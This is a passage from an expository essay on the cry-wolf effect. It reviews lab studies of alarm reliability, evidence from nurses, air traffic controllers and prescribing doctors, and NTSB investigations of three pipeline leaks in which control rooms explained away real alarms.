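Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. About 10 percent responded to either all of the alarms or none.

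Responding to alarms in proportion to their reliability, which is known as probability matching, gains nothing for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 25 percent of alarms are true and he acts on a random 25 percent of them, he will be right 62.5 percent of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), whereas ignoring every alarm would make him right 75 percent of the time. The habit extends beyond alarms. *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, by Ellerby and Tunney, describes a general human tendency to spread choices among options even when this lowers the total reward.

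An operator who matched their response rate to the detector in the worked example would act on only 1 percent of its alerts, because 1 percent were true, and would ignore 99 of every 100 dangers it detected.

Manzey and colleagues studied the choice in more detail in four experiments with 256 students. The students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged containers of faulty product. The detector was the same throughout, but the researchers varied how common the faults were, so that between 10 and 90 percent of alarms were true. The students knew these odds. They gained two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one, so ignoring a true alarm was no worse than acting on a false one.

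In the first experiment, the students had no way to check an alarm. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of them, another 16 responded to some, and 3 responded to nearly all. Under the experiment's payoffs, ignoring every alarm maximized a student's score whenever fewer than half the alarms were true, and it left more time for the other task. The cry-wolf effect can therefore be a rational response to the incentives, although the same behavior would be reckless in a plant where ignoring one true alarm might lead to an explosion.

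In the later experiments, students could check an alarm against accurate data before deciding. The last column describes the groups for whom only 10 percent of alarms were true.

| Experiment | Checking an alarm | Response when 90 percent of alarms were false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (56 students) | Impossible | Ignored about 84 percent of alarms by the second half |
| 2 (80 students) | Took about 8 seconds | Checked nearly all of them |
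| 3 (60 students) | Took about 14 seconds | Still checked most of them |
| 4 (60 students) | As in experiment 2, with an extra task to do | Ignored most of them |

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when people could check an alarm. It did not return when checking took nearly twice as long, but it did when they were given a third task. When 90 percent of alarms were false, 3 of the 12 students in the fourth experiment ignored more than 90 percent of them.

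Surprisingly, students in the second experiment whose alarms were true only 10 percent of the time made the right decision after 98 percent of them, compared with 82 percent for students whose alarms were true 70 percent of the time. The first group checked almost everything, while the second often trusted the alarm without checking and reworked good containers. But checking slowed work on the other task, in which students with unreliable alarms completed about 61 orders, compared with about 75 for similar students in the first experiment.

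The students were more willing to risk a needless action than a miss, even though the two errors lost them the same number of points. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical-plant story made misses seem more serious, or that people find it easier to forgive themselves for obeying an alarm than for ignoring one. Operators protecting real plants might check even more carefully, but they also hear alarms for years, whereas these students heard them for less than an hour.

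In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants watched road scenes and ignored the warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable. The paper cites some earlier driving studies in which people complied less when there were more false alarms, and others in which compliance hardly changed. One possible reason is that people watching a road can often see the hazard for themselves, so a warning adds little.

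### Compliance and reliance

An alerting system affects how operators behave both when it sounds and when it is silent. Compliance means acting when the alert sounds, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it doesn't. Meyer, who developed this distinction in papers published in 2001 and 2004, argued that different errors should affect each one. False alarms give operators reason to comply less, while misses give them reason to rely less on the system and watch the raw data themselves.

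Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people keep compliance and reliance separate. They asked 32 students to follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. Three groups had an automated aid meant to alert them when the gauge went out of range. The aid was perfect for one group, prone to false alarms for another and prone to misses for the third. A fourth group had no aid. The accuracy column gives *d′* for the students' final decisions.

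| Aid | True alerts | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |

Students whose aid gave false alarms detected failures less accurately and more slowly than students with no aid. The aid that missed failures did not clearly harm detection. It also did not reduce compliance, since students responded to its alerts as fast as those with the perfect aid did.

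False alarms seemed to reduce reliance too. The aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. But they followed the moving target less accurately even before any alert, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that a few dozen false alarms may convince people that the whole system is unreliable, because a false alarm is obvious and annoying while a miss may pass unnoticed. They also suggest that the alerts themselves may have been distracting, since the aid prone to false alarms sounded 72 times and the other faulty aid only 8. The experiment had about eight students in each group, too few to separate these explanations.

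Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance, but their experiments were poorly suited to detect such an effect. The groups with the most false alarms also had the fewest misses, so the system's silence was more dependable for them. This could have hidden any loss of reliance caused by false alarms.

It is still open to argument whether designers should worry more about false alarms or misses. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (2025) cites research suggesting that false alarms usually reduce trust less than misses do, and says this has encouraged designers to accept more false alarms. The students in Dixon's study, however, performed worse with false alarms than with misses. Both findings could be right, because people may keep trusting an aid that gives false alarms and still lose time to them.

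### Air traffic controllers

Laboratory participants have little at stake, so it matters more whether professionals stop responding to alarms at work. Air traffic control is a good place to test this because a computer warns controllers when two aircraft appear likely to come too close, and radar records show what the controllers did next.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 conflict alerts at five American facilities and judged 47 percent to be false. They did not find that controllers at facilities with more false alerts responded more slowly or less often to true ones, or that aircraft there came too close more often. This suggests that the controllers had not learned to disregard alerts. In many cases, they had acted before the alert sounded.

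This is good evidence that false alarms do not always make people stop listening, but it fits the laboratory results better than it first appears to. Slightly more than half the alerts were true, and people in Getty's experiment slowed down only when the share of true alerts fell well below that. The controllers could also check each alert on the radar display they were already watching, much like the students in Manzey's second experiment. Five facilities may also have been too few to detect a modest trend.

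Other alerts in air traffic control are much less reliable. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings in en route centers were nuisance alerts. They based these estimates partly on how often and when controllers responded, so the figures cannot show whether controllers were right to ignore the alerts. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a 2007 study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but many alerts were very brief.

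*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of upper airspace in West Africa, warns that controllers may start to ignore alerts when false conflict alerts are frequent and sound the same as other alarms. The laboratory work also predicts a stronger cry-wolf effect when most alerts are false, so a study like Wickens's would be more informative for the low-altitude warnings than for conflict alerts that are true half the time.

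### Nurses and bedside monitors

Hospitals provide the most detailed field evidence. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms went off. They called an alarm valid if it correctly described the patient's condition, and actionable if it led to treatment or consultation, or should have. They used these terms instead of "true" and "false".

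In intensive care, 76 percent of alarms about patients' conditions were valid, but only 13 percent were actionable. On the general ward, 39 percent were valid and 1 percent were actionable. Heart-rate alarms on the ward showed the gap most clearly, because 87 percent correctly reported a rate outside the set limits but none required anyone to act. A nurse would learn that these alarms didn't matter, even though the sensors were working well.

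Bonafide and colleagues found that when no clinician was in the room, nurses took a median of 3.3 minutes to check on an intensive-care patient after a potentially critical alarm, and 9.8 minutes on the ward. They took longer when the same patient had produced more nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours. This fits the cry-wolf effect, but the study could not adjust for workload, and a nurse whose patient set off many alarms may simply have been busy.

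Bonafide's group followed this with a larger study on a medical unit. It covered 551 hours of video, 38 nurses and 100 children, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable. As reported in Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), this time the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. Several other things did:

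| Circumstance | Response time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes for other alarms |
| One patient per nurse | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes with more than two patients |
| Nurse with less than a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes with more experience |
| Patient with earlier alarms that needed intervention | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes without |
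| No family in the room | 6.3 minutes | 11.7 minutes with family present |

Most of these differences fit the rule for acting. A lethal heart rhythm has a very large *M*, so the nurse should respond even if the alarm is probably false. A child who has already needed help has a higher base rate of danger. Relatives in the room can call for help, which lowers the risk of waiting. The nurses seem to have applied a different second threshold to each alarm rather than trusting all of them less.

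The result does not rule out a slower form of the cry-wolf effect. When more than 99 percent of alarms require no action, a nurse will have learned this long before any given two-hour period. Response times alone cannot show whether experienced nurses respond more slowly because of years of false alarms or because they are better at judging which alarms can wait.

### How often doctors override drug alerts

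Prescribing software warns doctors when a drug may interact badly with another or with the patient's condition. The doctor usually has to click past the warning to continue, so the software records each override. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports a meta-analysis in which clinicians overrode 79.8 percent of drug-interaction alerts (95 percent confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7 percent). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent.

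An override rate alone is not a measure of how well doctors choose which alerts to override. If 20 of every 100 alerts deserve action and a doctor overrides 80, he may have overridden only the 80 that didn't deserve action, or all 20 that did and 60 others. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2 percent in one study to more than 90 percent in another. Differences in the alerts, the doctors and the reviewers' standards could all contribute to this range.

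Ray and Wilson (2026), who examined systematic reviews of alerts for physicians, point out that the criteria for "alert fatigue" are poorly defined. Many authors nevertheless treat a high override rate as evidence of it. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that an override may instead be a response to a duplicate message or a known exception, or a justified clinical decision.

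*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that clicking past false alerts can become automatic, so doctors also dismiss the few alerts that matter. This would be a different failure from reading an alert and wrongly rejecting it. The reasons doctors record for overriding alerts are little help in telling the two failures apart, because doctors often choose a stock phrase such as "Will monitor".

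Doctors appear to override alerts less often when the alerts are more specific. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined software that warned doctors only when a patient had a gene variant that slows the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37 percent. They overrode 30 percent of alerts for patients who break the drugs down very slowly and 39 percent for patients with a milder slowdown, so they took at least some account of the size of the risk.

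The patient's history had a much larger effect. Doctors overrode 60 percent of alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before and, judging by the published totals, only about 4 percent of the rest. Having taken the drug without trouble is evidence that the genetic test doesn't provide, although it does not prove that a higher dose or longer use would be safe. Override rates also varied by department, from 4 percent in emergency medicine to 57 percent in rheumatology, where patients are likely to have used these drugs for years.

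Few researchers have tested the outcome that matters most, whether the alerts prevent harm. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review with searches to the end of 2024, describes the effect on patients as unproven. If most interaction alerts prevent nothing, persuading doctors to accept more of them would waste time and could deprive patients of useful drugs.

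### Following a wrong alert

People also believe false alerts. Dixon's students knew that one aid often gave false alarms, and they could have read the gauge themselves, but they still agreed with 35 percent of its false alarms. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes operators' apparent over-reliance on automation as a recognized source of bad outcomes.

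In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), participants followed an automated aid's advice on 75 percent of ordinary trials and on 68 percent of trials where the advice was wrong. The gap is small, so most people who accepted good advice would probably have accepted bad advice too. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants followed 85 percent of the wrong advice. Their stated trust in the aid explained only about a fifth of the variation in how often they complied, so asking operators whether they trust a system is a poor way to learn whether they check it.

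## Control rooms that judged real alarms to be false

Pipeline controllers usually have more time to judge an alarm than pilots, who may have only seconds. Controllers can also consult colleagues and check other readings, and stopping a pump is much less drastic than shutting down an engine in flight. Even so, they sometimes explain away alarms from a real leak for an entire night. The NTSB investigated three such cases: at Marshall, Michigan, in 2010; in San Pedro Bay, California, in 2021; and at Main Pass, off Louisiana, in 2023.

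### Marshall: an alarm with two explanations

At 17:58 on 25 July 2010, a 30-inch oil pipeline split open in a wetland at Marshall. Enbridge, its owner, ran it from a control room in Edmonton, Canada. According to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the control room did not learn of the rupture for more than 17 hours, during which the staff restarted the line twice. About 843,000 gallons of oil escaped, 81 percent of it during the restarts. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the cleanup had cost more than $767 million by 2012.

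The control room's leak-detection software calculated the expected flow and pressure in each section of the line and compared them with the actual readings. It sounded an alarm if too much oil was going missing. A "5-minute" alarm meant a large leak, and "20-minute" and "2-hour" alarms meant smaller ones.

Missing oil can also have a harmless cause called column separation. Where the pressure in a pipe falls low enough, some of the oil turns to vapor and leaves a gap in the column of liquid. Oil pumped in then fills the gap instead of coming out at the other end. Column separation is most common on high ground, and operators also see it when they start or stop a line. One remedy is to pump harder, which makes the spill much worse if the pipe has ruptured.

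A rupture also drains oil from a pipe and leaves a gap, so the software would indicate column separation in either case. Finding column separation therefore did not rule out a leak. But the staff in Edmonton treated the two as alternatives, and the supervisor on call that night told them they had to choose one.

### Who was supposed to decide

Four kinds of staff took part in the decisions. The last column describes the people on the Sunday night shift, who carried out both restarts.

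| Role | Formal job | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Runs the line and may shut it down for any safety reason | 3.5 years as an operator |
| Leak-detection analyst | Judges whether the software is working properly; outside the chain of command | 20 years as an operator, 2 as an analyst |
| Two shift leads | Manage the operators and help them troubleshoot | 11 and 8 years with the company |
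| On-call supervisor | Approves or rejects decisions the shift cannot settle | 20 years in operations, 1.5 as a supervisor |

The operator was authorized to stop the line without asking anyone, but in practice he relied on people whose technical knowledge Enbridge did not regularly test, since only operators had to requalify every three years. The company chose shift leads largely for their leadership skills, and one of them described himself as "first and foremost" a people leader. The night operator told investigators he had assumed they knew as much as he did, or more.

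The analyst's role was even less clear. The control room's procedures led operators to expect the analyst to call an alarm "valid" or "false", but the analysts' own flowchart used neither word. If the software showed vapor in the line, the analyst was to report that the software was unreliable and that starting the line was the operator's decision. Operators and analysts could therefore each believe that the other was responsible for ruling out a leak. After the accident, the night analyst said it was the operator's job to check the pressures for signs of a leak.

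During the night, however, he told a shift lead that the alarm was "false" because column separation made the software unreliable. An alarm from unreliable software gives little information either way, so his reason did not rule out a leak, and the staff still had to look for one by other means.

### Three shifts

The operator on duty when the pipe broke had 29 years of experience. He was requalifying after six months' leave, with a mentor who had 30 years of experience working beside him. He was carrying out a scheduled shutdown when three pressure-related alarms appeared almost at once, followed within five minutes by a 5-minute leak alarm. At 18:05, the shift's analyst, who had never operated a pipeline, attributed the leak alarm to column separation.

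The leak alarm then cleared by itself, and both operators stopped worrying about the low pressure at Marshall, which stayed at zero for ten hours. But the software compares flows, and a stopped line has no flow, so its alarms clear after a shutdown whether or not the pipe is leaking. The head of the analysts' group said this was common knowledge, though it was in neither the operators' procedures nor the analysts'.

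The night shift took over at about 20:00. Enbridge required the two shifts to exchange certain information but did not require them to write it down. The night operator and one of the shift leads later said that nobody had told them about the alarms. The operator did know that a pumping station upstream was closed for an inspection. He expected this to make the start difficult, so he had a harmless explanation for low pressure before he saw any.

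| Time | The warning | The response |
|---|---|---|
| 04:12 | A 5-minute leak alarm, eight minutes after the first restart | The analyst attributes it to column separation |
| 04:24 | More alarms, and almost no pressure beyond Marshall | A shift lead and the analyst tell the operator to keep pumping |
| 05:00 | The operator reports that the line should have filled by now | A shift lead checks the volumes and has him stop |
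| 06:35 | A shift lead tells the supervisor that they cannot fill the line | After hearing the analyst, the supervisor advises trying again |
| 07:09 | The operator at the receiving terminal cannot believe they are restarting | The restart goes ahead at 07:20 |
| 07:36 | Leak alarms resume | Pumping continues until 07:52 |
| 10:16 | A shift lead on the next shift asks whether to send someone to walk the line | A regional manager sees no need and accepts a third restart |

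At 05:00, the operator was pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at Sarnia, Ontario, had received only 71,062 gallons since pumping started. At that rate, he had put in more than five times as much as had come out. Under another company procedure, staff had to treat a difference of more than 10 percent as a confirmed leak.

The night operator suspected a leak. During the first restart, he told the terminal operator in Sarnia, at the far end of the line, that either the line had drained while it was idle "or else I'm leaking". After the second, he told the same colleague that it looked like a leak and that "something about this feels wrong". But according to the investigators' narrative, he told his shift lead that the filling time had run out. That is only a hint on Fischer and Orasanu's scale, and it doesn't mention the leak he suspected.

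The terminal operator told investigators that he had raised the possibility of a leak with both shift leads and the analyst, and that the analyst had dismissed it. The operator was busy with other problems and did not pursue it.

### Deferring to the expert

The NTSB concluded that the analyst had become the Enbridge team's de facto leader, although he had no authority over the supervisor or shift leads. He explained the alarm and proposed the remedy, which was to pump harder. The supervisor, who was supposed to lead, deferred to him, and neither the supervisor nor the shift leads used rank to silence an objector.

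Investigators compared this with Northwest 1482, whose captain let his first officer take the lead, and with the 2007 grounding of the passenger ship *Empress of the North*. A newly arrived third mate on his first watch left the ship's navigation to a helmsman, who steered onto rocks. The helmsman had been aboard for 17 months but had no mate's license.

The comparison is a little unfair to the supervisor in the pipeline case. The analyst had spent 20 years operating pipelines and was the only software specialist on the call, so it made sense to defer to him about whether the software was working. The mistake was to rely on his answer to decide whether the pipe was intact, which the pressure gauges and volumes could have shown better. The investigators also thought the supervisor lacked the technical knowledge to question him.

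The NTSB found similar confusion about roles when it investigated a gas pipeline explosion in San Bruno, California, that happened less than two months after the Marshall spill. Before the Marshall spill, Enbridge had trained its operators, analysts and shift leads separately. Its simulators could reproduce a leak but not the leak-detection alarms, so operators had practiced recognizing a leak by its pressure readings but not weighing those readings against an analyst's explanation.

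### Which base rate to use

Most leak alarms in Edmonton were harmless. The night analyst said that three of every five calls he received in a typical shift concerned column separation. Other staff said column separation or faulty instruments caused most alarms. The investigators thought it natural for the staff to expect the usual cause again.

But those figures covered the whole network. On this line, the control room had attributed only three alarms to column separation. All three came after the company reduced the pressure at Marshall a year earlier, and none was near Marshall. The ground there is also fairly flat, with a net rise of about 30 feet to the next pumping station. Column separation was therefore unlikely at Marshall, even though it was a common explanation across the network. The staff could have seen both the terrain and the alarm history on their displays, but the operators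 accepted the analysts' explanation without checking either.

The staff had some reason to distrust the software that night. Because the upstream station was closed, the software was not receiving live pressures from part of the line, and the analyst realized during the first restart that nobody had adjusted it. This error produced extra indications of column separation, but it did not explain why the pressure beyond Marshall never rose above 4 pounds per square inch, however hard the operator pumped.

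### Silence as evidence

The Monday operator questioned the missing volume as soon as he took over. He checked the earlier shifts' data, found the sudden pressure drop at the time of the Sunday shutdown, and told his shift lead. This was the best evidence so far, and it led to the 10:16 call to the regional manager in Chicago. The manager replied that he was "not convinced". He said that nobody had phoned and that in such good weather "if it's a rupture someone's going to notice that".

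His reasoning was sound in form. If a leak would have produced a phone call by then with probability *r*, and nobody would phone without a leak, then silence changes the odds of a leak like this:

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.9, a lack of calls cuts the odds of a leak to a tenth of what they were, but if *r* is 0.5, it only halves them. The manager assumed that *r* was close to 1, but only calls that reached Enbridge counted, and people who smell oil may not know whose it is.

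Residents had been calling 911 since 21:25 the night before. Firefighters searched for natural gas because the first caller had mentioned it, but their detectors found none, and they did not recognize the smell of crude oil. Dispatchers told later callers that crews had already investigated. Nobody called Enbridge until 11:17 on Monday, when a gas company employee reported oil in a creek. The control room closed the valves on either side of the rupture within about a minute.

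### How the ten-minute rule gave way

Enbridge had made the same mistake in 1991, when one of its pipelines ruptured at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, and spilled 1.7 million gallons. The Edmonton control room blamed column separation and faulty instruments, and kept pumping for more than an hour. The company then required operators to shut down and isolate a line if they could not explain abnormal pressure or flow within ten minutes.

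The procedure for suspected column separation contained the same limit. If the operator could not close the gap in ten minutes, he was to stop, and the shift lead was to have someone in the field look for a leak. The on-call supervisor could approve a restart only if no leak was found. The night shift ran the line for about an hour on the first attempt and half an hour on the second. Between the two attempts, a shift lead obtained the supervisor's approval but skipped the field check required first.

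A draft procedure made the first overrun seem acceptable. It let operators estimate how long a partly empty line would take to fill and start counting the ten minutes only after that time had passed. Enbridge had circulated it for comment two months earlier, and another operator on the shift had used it once, on a line the company had deliberately drained. One of the shift leads decided to follow it, knowing it was a draft. The procedure called for an estimate before the start, but he made his, about 20 minutes, with the pumps already running. He had to assume that the oil had drained somewhere harmless, which the ten-minute rule was meant to make people verify.

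One operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the limit. The NTSB compared this with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the space shuttle *Challenger*, in which each departure from a requirement made the next one easier until departures became normal. The comparison is based on limited testimony, but the draft supports it by showing that the company was preparing to write an exception into the rule. Meanwhile, Enbridge's managers were confident that any leak would be small because they believed operators would stop within ten minutes.

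Under a different rule, which would have applied even earlier, three or more signs of a leak required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls to field staff. The Sunday operator had at least three, but the line was already shutting down, so he may have thought there was nothing left to do. If he had made the emergency calls, someone could still have gone to Marshall that evening, before either restart.

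### A junior analyst's label

In 2005, five years before the rupture, Enbridge hired a contractor, PII Pipeline Solutions, to search the line for cracks with an ultrasonic tool. On the section that later ruptured, a junior analyst at PII classified six features as "crack fields", or clusters of small cracks. During a final quality check, a supervisor overruled the analyst and changed all six to "crack-like", which meant single cracks.

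The change mattered because Enbridge used different rules for the two categories. It would dig up a crack field if the longest crack was at least 2.5 inches. For a single crack, it used the depth and the calculated pressure at which the pipe would fail, and none of the six met those criteria. PII looked at the data again after the accident and agreed with the junior analyst that the feature that had failed was a crack field. Its longest crack was 3.5 inches, so with the original label, Enbridge would probably have dug it up in 2005.

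The supervisor may not have realized that the new label made a repair less likely, since a single crack 51.6 inches long does not sound less serious than a cluster of short ones. The investigation report describes no objection from the junior analyst. Errors in Enbridge's own calculation also kept the pipe in the ground. The investigators found that correcting any one of several assumptions in it would have put the feature on the list for digging.

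### San Pedro Bay: eight alarms

In January 2021 two container ships dragged their anchors across an underwater oil pipeline off Huntington Beach, California. Cracks grew in the damaged section until it began to leak on 1 October. The NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024) describes how controllers on an offshore platform and colleagues on shore spent the next 14 hours troubleshooting the leak alarms.

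| Alarm | Time | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16:10 | Kept pumping for an hour, stopped for half an hour, then restarted |
| 2 | 17:52 | Stopped and had the platform checked for oil |
| 3 | 19:15 | Stopped after 27 minutes; the pipeline superintendent came in and rebooted the leak-detection system |
| 4 | 20:39 | Stopped, then switched to another flow meter |
| 5 | 21:23 | Stopped for 20 minutes |
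| 6 | 22:01 | Stopped after 32 minutes |
| 7 | 23:30 | Kept pumping to compare volumes by hand, then stopped and sent out a boat in the dark |
| 8 | 05:28 | Stopped for good at 06:04 and asked for a search in daylight |

At 08:09 the boat's crew found a strip of oil a mile and a half long. An estimated 588 barrels (about 24,700 gallons) had leaked, and the damage came to about $160 million. The federal pipeline regulator calculated that only about 34 barrels, or 6 percent of the total, had escaped in the first five minutes after the first alarm.

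The company's emergency procedure directed controllers, in bold red letters, to shut down the pipeline if the system indicated a leak. They stopped the pump after most alarms, sometimes within a minute, but they used each stop as a step in troubleshooting and then restarted the pump. The procedure also required them to isolate the pipe by closing valves at three points, which they did not do until they had confirmed the spill.

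They had reasons to suspect a false alarm. A fault in the equipment that separates water from oil had filled the line with a mixture that was about half water, compared with the usual 0.5 percent. They fixed the fault only about ten minutes before the first leak alarm. The platform had also been losing contact with the shore all day, and each loss set off a separate alarm, six of them in one two-hour period. "It happens to us all the time," the day controller said of the lost signals, explaining why he had not thought of a leak.

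The investigators found no correlation between the communication alarms and the leak alarms, so the crew had come to distrust the leak alarms partly because the communication alarms were unreliable. In laboratory studies of the cry-wolf effect, people usually hear a single alarm that is often wrong. The day controller's explanation suggests that distrust can spread to other alarms in the same room, although the night controller had also experienced false leak alarms on this pipeline.

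The evidence for a leak grew during the night. The crew let the line settle, rebooted the software and switched flow meters, and each time the alarm came back within 10 to 17 minutes of restarting the pump. Because of these changes, the repeated alarms were stronger evidence than repeats from one faulty sensor would have been. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the crew first put the chance of a leak at 10 percent and the chances of excess water, a software fault and a bad meter at 30 percent each. If the reboot and the new meter ruled out the last two, the chance of a leak would rise to 10 in 40, or 25 percent, without any new sign of oil.

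Between 00:20 and 02:20, the crew compared the meter readings at both ends of the pipe by hand and found that 16 to 20 barrels an hour were going missing. This test did not depend on the software they distrusted, so it should have settled whether there was a leak. They stopped the pump, but when the boat's crew reported no oil, they started it again a minute later.

The NTSB blamed poor training for the controllers' response. The company could not show that it had rehearsed an emergency shutdown in the previous five years, and the controllers had no formal training in understanding the leak-detection system. Investigators gave less weight to fatigue. The day controller had slept only about two hours before his shift, but the experienced night controller agreed with his decisions. That agreement is weaker evidence against fatigue for the later alarms, because colleagues had woken the night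 controller early in the afternoon to help with the water problem. He had probably been awake for about 15 hours when he made the last restart.

### Main Pass: a leak without an alarm

In the third case, an underwater landslide pulled apart a fitting on an oil pipeline southeast of Venice, Louisiana, on the evening of 15 November 2023, and about 1.1 million gallons of oil escaped. According to the NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release*, the control system's data indicated a leak for more than 11 hours but never triggered an alert, and the controller did not shut the line down because he was unsure the data were accurate.

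The Associated Press' *NTSB says company failed to shut down oil pipeline* (2025) reports that the controller noticed changes in pressure about 45 minutes after starting work at 18:00. Less oil was leaving the pipe than entering it, and by about 00:30 none was coming out. He told investigators that his supervisor had recommended keeping the line running as the pressure fell. Even after the flow stopped, he and his colleagues blamed faulty equipment. The day shift noticed the trend the next morning, and the company began to shut the line down at about 06:30.

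An alarm marks a moment when someone has to respond, but here the readings worsened gradually over nearly six hours, and no single reading required a decision. Captains who failed to go around similarly watched an approach deteriorate second by second. Third Coast, the pipeline's owner, has since added a leak alarm with a threshold based on past flows.

The NTSB links this accident to the other two and says that leak-detection tools reduce controllers' uncertainty. That is probably right, but the crews at Marshall and San Pedro Bay had such tools and doubted them all night. The Main Pass crew dismissed a flow reading of zero because they suspected the equipment, and they would have suspected an alarm too.

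The US Department of Transportation has proposed a penalty of $9,622,054, the largest ever proposed in a pipeline safety case, for alleged violations connected with the spill.

### Checks that could not find the leak

All three crews preferred explanations that blamed the equipment or the flow, not the pipe. They differed in what made them suspicious and in how hard they looked for a leak.

| | Marshall | San Pedro Bay | Main Pass |
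|---|---|---|---|
| Main warning | Leak alarms, low pressure, missing volume | Leak alarms, missing volume | Missing volume, falling pressure; no alarm |
| Preferred explanation | Column separation | Excess water, lost signals, faulty equipment | Faulty equipment |
| Search for oil during the delay | None | The platform, then the water at night | None reported |
| Delay | Over 17 hours | About 14 hours | Over 11 hours |
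| Oil released (gallons) | 843,000 | 24,700 | 1.1 million |

The San Pedro Bay crew searched the hardest, but in places and conditions that gave them little chance of finding the leak. The leak-detection system wrongly located the leak at mile 0, on the platform itself, so they inspected the platform repeatedly, found no oil, and took this as more evidence that the alarm was false. The boat's crew then searched the sea before dawn with a spotlight and flashlights. By the formula for silence, a search with a small chance of finding a leak should barely change anyone's mind when it finds nothing, yet the controllers restarted the pump because of this one.

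A ship's crew had already seen the oil and reported a slick at 18:30, a little over two hours after the first alarm, and a satellite image taken at 18:58 showed a possible spill. The reports went to government agencies, which did not know where the oil came from and did not tell the pipeline company. At Marshall, too, the public noticed signs of the leak within hours and reported them to someone other than the operator. In both cases, the control room might have learned of the leak before midnight if it had phoned the local authorities to ask about smells or slicks.

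Such a call takes minutes, and even a needless shutdown costs little compared with a large spill. Suppose that stopping the Marshall line for a day would have cost $10 million (an invented figure) and that a prompt stop would have avoided half of the $767 million cleanup. Under the rule for acting on doubtful alerts, stopping was worthwhile if the chance of a leak was above about 2.5 percent. The night operator, who thought a leak was one of two possibilities, surely put the chance well above that.

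### A change of shift

The Monday operator at Marshall and the day shift at Main Pass recognized the trend soon after coming on duty. They had not spent the night defending an explanation, and they saw the whole record at once instead of one reading at a time. At San Pedro Bay, the controller who finally stopped the pump had also just started a shift, but he was one of the two who had dismissed the first alarm. A few hours' sleep and the approaching sunrise may explain his decision better than a fresh point of view does.

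Warnings can also get lost at handovers. At Marshall, nobody passed on the leak alarm at the Sunday evening handover. Someone who sees the problem afresh still has to persuade the person who decides. At Main Pass, the company began shutting down after the day shift spotted the trend. At Marshall, the Monday operator convinced his shift leads that the matter needed checking, but the regional manager they called was willing to let them start the line a third time.

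## Accidents in which a crew member and a machine both warned

At Marshall, the leak alarms and the night operator's suspicion both pointed to a rupture, and his superiors still had him restart the line. Two warnings should be harder to dismiss than one, especially if they rest on separate evidence. Two sources of warning also failed together in the 1999 crash of a Korean Air freighter, the 2010 crash of Airblue Flight 202, and the 2023 implosion of the submersible *Titan*.

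### The arithmetic of two warnings

The strength of a warning is its likelihood ratio, *L*, which is how many times likelier the warning is in danger than in safety. If two warnings are independent, their ratios multiply:

odds after both = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂

Suppose an alert about a rare danger leaves a 1 percent chance that the danger is real, as in the earlier base-rate example. The odds are then 1 to 99. A colleague also gives a warning, one that is ten times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not. The odds rise to 10 to 99, and the chance of danger rises to 10/109, or about 9 percent.

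The colleague's warning also makes acting easier to justify. If the chance that the warning is true is 1 percent, acting is worthwhile if ignoring a true warning is more than 99 times as bad as acting needlessly. At 9 percent, ignoring a true warning only has to be about ten times as bad.

Independence here means that the alert does not make the colleague more likely to speak, either when there is danger or when there is none. A colleague who simply repeats the alert is not independent. He would say the same thing whether or not the danger was real, so his *L* is 1 and the chance of danger stays at 1 percent.

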